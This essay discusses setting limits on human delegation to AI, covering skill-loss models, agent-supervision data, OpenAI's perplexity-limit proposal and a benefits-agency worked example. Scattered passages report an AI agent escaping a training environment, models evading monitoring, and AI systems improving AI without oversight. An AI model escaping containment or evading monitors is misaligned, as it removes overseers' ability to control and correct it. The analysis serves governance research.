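A small difference in delegation leads to a small difference in skill if the share of tasks delegated is fixed, but if the share can adjust, one person ends up doing everything expertly and the other can do nothing. Feedback alone causes this abrupt change, so anyone who keeps the share fixed avoids it. Better AI moves the tipping point closer. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the same person would have to delegate less than about 11% of tasks at the start to be safe.

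Huang and Vishnoi present this as a possibility and do not calibrate the model to human behavior. In the model, the loss isn't permanent. If people stop using AI, their skill eventually recovers from any level above zero. They stay stuck only while AI is available and they keep choosing it.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate a danger level in *The enrichment paradox*, using K for the AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability while K is below 0.80, but only 59% at 0.85 and 16% at 0.90. The researchers place the critical threshold at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

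The evidence for this threshold is thin, though it looks like the kind of number a boundary needs. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in four fields from one observed decline in each, which they acknowledge leaves "zero degrees of freedom". The fit would have matched almost any decline. Their larger test compares school math scores in 15 countries with internet adoption, a poor substitute for delegation to AI. On their scale, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. The collapse could still come, since skills fade slowly, but nothing so far confirms it.

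They also call the loss nearly irreversible, but their equation doesn't support this very well. They put the timescale for recovering from zero capability at about 100 time units, where one unit is 1 divided by the learning rate. But if people stop delegating, the equation brings capability from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6 units and to 90% in another 2.2, so recovery is slow at first but possible.

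Other models have thresholds too. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), capability collapses if it falls below a minimum level. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) models a threshold for whole societies, in which accurate AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning and so add less to shared knowledge. These models show that a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce a tipping point, but they don't show that one exists in reality.

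Evidence of a tipping point might include similar groups drifting far apart, losses that speed up, or skills that fail to return after AI is withdrawn. The Norwegian trial looked for lasting loss over months and found none. Overall, the evidence suggests that after using AI, people sometimes perform worse without it, at least for a while. That would fit a risk that grows gradually, as with land clearing, better than a threshold like that of an ice sheet.

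Reversing delegation takes power and motive as well as skill. A hospital can switch off a program and go back to its old routine, but a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and runs its courts and police with AI may have nobody left with both the power and the motive to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Davidson expects people to understand a gradual problem better as it develops and to respond then. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process will weaken the institutions that would have to respond, and experiments on individuals can't settle that disagreement.

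### How far has delegation gone?

Most American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, but only about one in six use it every day. The table compares the August 2026 figures from Gallup with those that Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, reported from a survey in August 2025:

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
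| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

These figures measure use, which is much broader than delegation. An employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym every morning counts as a daily user, and so does one who lets an AI system run the payroll.

Data on AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands and sending messages, are more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

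The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about delegation in other fields.

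Having "a person involved" can also add little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe, so the company ran an experiment in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

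In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, moving away from human approval made the work safer by this measure, which complicates any baseline that treats human approval as safe.

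When Claude Code proposed a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Programmers seem to have handed over many of the small steps while keeping more control over the direction of the work. The surveys and usage data don't show whether the same is true in governments, courts and armies, where the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would matter most.

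## How could a limit on delegation to AI be set?

Several researchers have applied planetary boundaries to AI, but most of them would limit something other than delegation. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, recommends keeping AI development within the existing boundaries. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose a tenth boundary for the heat that AI gives off. Heat is a weak candidate at present because all human energy use, including AI's, releases only about 0.04 watts of heat per square meter of Earth's surface, while human radiative forcing is 3.1 watts per square meter.

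Other proposals focus on AI's effects on society. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies Raworth's doughnut to AI by comparing 2022 data with a hypothetical future. In that future, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but its unequal benefits harm employment, equality and social cohesion. Precision farming reduces land clearing and nutrient pollution, while data centers use more water and emit more CO2. This approach is good for tracking side effects, but a country could do well on every measure even if nobody there could still run a hospital without AI.

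*Silicon Boundaries* (2026), a slide deck on the University of Oxford's sustainable finance website, copies the framework more directly. It defines its boundaries as thresholds where AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits, and warns that crossing them can trigger irreversible tipping points. But AI's harms can overtake its benefits gradually, without any tipping point, and a society could reach a tipping point while the benefits still looked larger than the harms. The definition repeats the confusion between boundaries and thresholds that has caused much trouble for the planetary framework.

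*Position* (2026), which argues for "planet-centered" AI, points out that AI safety research mostly studies whether AI systems pursue the goals people intended and stay controllable. Even well-behaved systems can make existing crises worse when enough people use them. A focus on goals and control also misses a risk of delegation, because people could come to depend on AI systems that do exactly what they are told.

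### Limits on what an AI system may do

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits on how much agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals independently) developers may build into AI systems, and compares these limits to emission standards. Such limits would restrict each system but not how widely people use it, so a thousand simple programs that each stay within them could together run a whole ministry.

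Some software researchers address delegation more directly by asking what people should permit. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) define this boundary as a set of decisions about what a system may do, how much authority it has, who oversees it and how people get control back. They complain that developers now bury these decisions in prompts and settings. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts permission into five levels. At the first, an AI agent carries out a small task only when someone asks. At the third, it works through several steps under supervision, and at the fifth, it acts alone within rules people wrote in advance. These levels don't depend on capability, so an organization can give a weaker model more permission than a stronger one.

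*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) lets an agent act alone if the action is likely enough to meet all the rules, and the required likelihood rises with the stakes. For example, a benefits office might let an agent send a reminder letter if doing so is 90% likely to meet the rules, but require 99.9% before the agent stops a family's payments. The agent has to ask when an action is near the limit, and refuse or pass the case to a person when it is beyond the limit.

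For the most serious decisions, *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes "sovereignty boundaries" around three kinds of authority: making decisions that are very hard to reverse (such as using force), controlling critical resources (such as weapons or energy systems), and expanding an AI system's own powers without outside approval.

These proposals are about which decisions an AI system may make. They would be useful in almost any organization, but they don't measure how much is delegated in total. A government could follow sensible rules for each of its AI systems and still delegate so much work that it could no longer function without them.

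### The dispute over perplexity

The proposal that has drawn the most attention comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, published on November 30, 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

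They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) If a model gave three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

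Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures earlier that month and suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems he named: companies' scores are hard to compare, perplexity is detached from the tests people use to decide what is safe, it misses advances outside the first stage of training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

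In the language of planetary boundaries, perplexity would be the control variable. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can monitor what AI models do, so the danger would be losing that ability. Constantin notes that OpenAI gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. No company can break the limit until someone supplies a number, but Downes's criticism still seems too harsh for a first proposal, and OpenAI does say that society has to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

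Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for things like solving problems and writing working code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives some of the scores Kaplan used to show how much this second stage matters, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. All four models are from OpenAI:

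| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from outside pretraining.

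Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick easily, but would find it harder to judge a company that switched to a different training goal or split words up differently, because the company might have good technical reasons.

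The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, companies could stay within the limit and still increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

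In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might do less, since no limit was in force during the period studied, and companies that faced one would put more effort into other kinds of training.

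Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worth having if a reasonable outside party enforced it, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They worry most that companies would build up unused improvements in training methods while the limit held, so capability could jump when it ended or someone broke it.

Perplexity does reasonably well on the 2009 criteria for control variables when it comes to availability of data, because companies already measure it and two have now published their figures, but it does worse on coverage and reliability. A deeper problem is that nobody knows which level of perplexity is dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. By contrast, researchers can defend a range of 350 to 450 ppm for CO2.

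Alongside loss, Kaplan wants to track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two are still measures of capability. A government could stay within any limit on them and still hand every benefit decision in the country to a model from last year. It could also delegate much less to a much more capable model, using it only to answer staff questions. A limit on delegation, however, would not stop a very capable model from escaping a test.

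The third measure is closer to delegation, since AI research is a task that companies are handing over to AI. Kaplan's main fear is that AI systems will build better ones without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The first two of these could serve as control variables for delegation, though only inside AI companies.

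### What could measure delegation more widely?

Three candidates for delegation do quite differently on the same 2009 criteria:

| Control variable | Applies widely? | Reliable? | Data available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that no person reviews | Yes | Poor, since people can approve without checking | Some, from computer logs |
| Retained capacity | Mostly, except for work people could never do | Fairly good, if the tests are realistic | Little, without regular drills |
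| Dependence on one supplier | Yes | Partial, since it doesn't measure the damage from a failure | Some, from contracts |

The most obvious measure to limit is the share of decisions that no one reviews, but it can be very misleading. If an official signs off on every decision, the share is zero, even if the official reads none of them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused only about one dangerous command in seven. An office whose reviewers caught serious errors at that rate would still have an unreviewed share of zero, while letting through about six of every seven.

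The variable also counts a parking permit and a prison sentence as one decision each. *Toward a Science of Intent* points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules in advance instead of approving every action. A tax office doesn't need a person to check each automatic refund if people wrote the rule, tested it and can change it. A high share of unreviewed decisions could therefore mean either that people have lost control or that they are using it sensibly.

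Dependence on one supplier is a good measure of how many agencies could fail together. If ten agencies use different AI systems and one system breaks down, the other nine agencies can lend staff to the one affected, but if all ten use the same system, they will all need extra staff in the same week. Contracts can hide this dependence, because three suppliers may have built their products on the same underlying model. The measure also doesn't cover how well an agency would cope after a failure. An agency that gets all its AI from one company but keeps its full staff may be safer than one with three suppliers and no staff.

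Retained capacity, the share of a delegated task that people could still do properly if the AI were withdrawn, is closest to what is worth protecting, but data on it are lacking. To collect them, an agency would have to switch the AI off now and then, as the colonoscopy studies did, and measure how much of the work its people could still do. It could not announce these tests too far ahead, or managers would bring in extra staff for the day.

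Someone also has to define "properly", and the definition should stay fixed. Suppose staff get 95% of decisions right and an AI system gets 99% right. If the agency then raises its standard to 99%, measured retained capacity drops to zero, although nobody has lost any skill. For some work, such as checking millions of card payments for fraud, each within a fraction of a second, people never had the capacity, so there is nothing to retain.

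### An example: a benefits agency

Suppose a government agency receives 1 million benefit claims a year at a steady rate, and AI now decides most of them. The agency starts with no backlog, and its managers think it could tolerate a backlog of up to 50,000 claims, about 18 days' worth. How many claims must its staff still be able to handle on their own?

If the AI fails for D months and staff can handle a share r of the incoming claims, the backlog grows like this:

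backlog = (1,000,000 / 12) × D × (1 − r)

To keep the backlog at or below 50,000, the agency needs:

r ≥ 1 − 0.6/D

| Length of AI failure | Minimum retained capacity |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 90% |

The failures that matter here are rarer and worse than a server crash, which lasts only hours. The supplier might go bankrupt, for example, or a court might order the agency to stop using the system. Suppose the managers expect such a failure to last between two and six months. The zone of increasing risk then runs from 90% down to 70%, because danger grows as capacity falls, as it does with forest cover. Below 70%, even a two-month failure would create an intolerable backlog. If the agency followed the planetary method, it would set its boundary at 90%, the safe end of the zone.

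The calculation uses only the number of claims, the length of a failure (D) and the backlog people are willing to accept, so it needs no historical baseline. It doesn't matter how many people worked at the agency in 2022 or how good they were. An agency that opened last year and has used AI from its first day could do the same calculation. Evidence can settle the number of claims and improve the estimate of D, but the acceptable backlog of 50,000 is a judgment about how many people may reasonably be left waiting for money they need.

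Under a 90% limit, AI could decide every claim, provided that enough staff stayed in practice to take over. The limit restricts how much of its own ability the agency can lose, not the share of work that AI does, so an agency willing to pay for reserve staff can delegate a lot.

The reserve can also be smaller if the agency can rebuild quickly. Suppose its capacity rises steadily after the AI fails and reaches 100% after M months, because former staff come back or new ones finish their training. The average shortfall over that time is half the initial one, so the requirement falls to:

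r ≥ 1 − 1.2/M

If rebuilding takes two months, 40% is enough even if the AI never comes back, but the agency needs 90% if rebuilding takes a year. A list of recently retired caseworkers who have agreed to return might therefore be more useful than a large permanent reserve.

The agency could also have based its limit on past variation, as the freshwater boundary does. Suppose that in the ten years before AI, its staff could handle at least 94% of incoming claims in 95% of months. The limit would then be 94%, because anything lower would be unusual by past standards.

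A limit based on past variation would be looser for an agency that had been badly run. If strikes and unfilled jobs had often left another agency short of people, its figure might be 75%. A six-month AI failure would then leave 125,000 claims waiting, two and a half times what the first agency can tolerate. Past variation also comes from months when staffing dipped and then recovered, which is very different from half a year without AI. A new agency would have no past variation to base a limit on.

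Another way is to copy the rule for novel entities and allow no untested delegation. Before AI could decide any type of claim, the agency would have to run it alongside its staff on a sample of cases, compare the errors, and hold a drill with the AI switched off. This rule doesn't need a baseline of past staffing either, and it works for new uses, where nobody can yet estimate how long a failure would last. It also prevents a problem that *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes, in which permission for a narrow use expands into permission for a wider one without anyone noticing. For example, staff might start by using AI summaries of medical evidence and end up deciding claims on the summaries alone.

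But a testing rule doesn't limit the total amount of delegation. The agency could test every type of claim, find that the AI does well on all of them, and let its last caseworker go. The drill would prevent this only if the agency repeated it and had a pass mark, which the backlog calculation can provide. Testing and retained capacity therefore work best together, with testing as the condition for handing over each type of claim and retained capacity as the limit on the total.

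### What if people delegate too little?

A limit on delegation can do harm too. Suppose an agency handles a million claims a year, and caseworkers wrongly decide 8% of them while AI would wrongly decide 4%. If the agency refuses to use AI, it makes 40,000 more mistakes a year. In medicine, people can die as a result of such a limit. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found growths more often with AI than before they had it, so withholding it might have led them to miss some cancers. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* warns that overly restrictive boundaries can preserve poor human practice, and recommends revising them based on how well the AI performs.

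This is a good argument for a floor as well as a limit, much as the doughnut has an inner edge. The floor might require the agency to use AI for any type of claim on which careful tests show AI makes fewer mistakes. The floor and the limit don't have to conflict, because they apply to different quantities. The agency could let AI decide 80% of claims to satisfy the floor and still be able to handle 90% of them without it.

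What conflicts with the limit is the budget. If staff time costs $50 per claim, raising retained capacity from 70% to 90% costs up to $10 million a year. In a six-month failure, it would reduce the backlog from 150,000 claims to 50,000. The agency can work out what it is paying for each claim it keeps out of the backlog:

| Yearly chance of a six-month failure | Claims kept out of the backlog, on average | Cost per claim |
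|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 a year | $1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 a year | $10,000 |

Paying $1,000 might be reasonable when a late payment can make a family lose its home. At $10,000, the agency would probably do better to accept a lower limit and save some of the money for emergency payments. The safe end of the range, where planetary boundaries are set, therefore isn't always the best place for a limit. Setting it there could be wasteful when a failure is rare and people can largely repair its consequences. The true cost would be lower if the reserve staff did useful work, such as handling difficult cases and appeals, which would also keep them in practice.

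### Rivals and critical offices

Unlike a benefits agency, an insurance company has competitors. If one insurer keeps enough people to handle 90% of its claims and another keeps almost none, the second can charge less and take the first one's customers. The cautious insurer might go out of business long before any AI failure showed that its caution was justified. AI companies face the same pressure. OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent escaped a training environment, it paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It uses this as part of its case for shared limits.

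Within one country, the usual solution is to impose the limit on everyone. Regulators already require banks to hold capital they could use more profitably, because otherwise competition would push banks to copy the most reckless one. Regulators could similarly require a reserve of trained people and test it with surprise drills, as they test banks with stress tests. Setting a limit between countries is much harder. An army that insists on human decisions may fear losing to one that doesn't, and no regulator can inspect both. A limit on delegation therefore seems more realistic for hospitals, courts and public services than for the military, where it might matter most.

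An agency can also meet its limit on average while one of its offices falls well below it. Suppose the agency has ten offices of equal size, each able to tolerate a tenth of the total backlog. Nine have a retained capacity of 95% and one has 45%. The average is 90%, so the agency meets its limit. But if the AI fails everywhere, the office at 45% will exceed its share of the backlog in about 33 days.

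The average is the right measure only if staff can take on other offices' work. If all ten offices handle the same kind of claim, staff in nine of them can take on the tenth's extra work. But if the tenth is the only one that handles emergency disability payments, the average is nearly useless. The problem is even greater across a whole country, where thousands of spare benefits clerks can't stand in for a few missing air traffic controllers. A national limit would need separate minimums for critical jobs, like the regional limits for forests, so that a surplus in one job couldn't offset a shortage in another.

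Retained capacity is the wrong variable for some decisions. The benefits example treats delay as the main harm, and an agency can clear a backlog later, but staff can't reverse an AI system's decision to fire a missile once it has been launched. A limit for such decisions should depend on whether a person can stop the action beforehand, so the sovereignty boundaries in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* are a better model than a reserve of staff.

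### Should people eventually hand over more?

The discussion so far assumes that people should be able to take work back from AI. In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether this should always be possible. Altman told the *New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or on purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. A week later, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should.

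Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, while Axios stood by its report. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction is useful, and most people would probably accept it for cars, but it is harder to apply to the benefits agency. Although deciding one claim is a task and deciding who deserves support is part of governing, benefit rules are full of vague terms, such as "reasonable effort to find work", and a system that interprets them a million times a year is in practice helping to make the policy. Parliament could still change the law, but it would need officials who understood the cases well enough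 to notice the system's effect on policy. This is another reason to keep some human capacity, and the backlog formula doesn't include it.

People who want to delegate more to AI in the long run also have a reasonable argument. If AI eventually makes fairer and more accurate decisions than any official, keeping humans in control will mean worse decisions for the people affected. The reserve would also become harder to justify each year, as the gap between the staff and the AI grew and the staff had less to do.

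Even so, someone who holds this view could accept a limit for now. Nobody yet knows how well AI would handle that much authority over many years, and delegating too much is harder to correct than delegating too little. An agency that keeps its caseworkers can hand over more next year, but one that lets them go too early may need a year or more to train replacements, while claimants wait.
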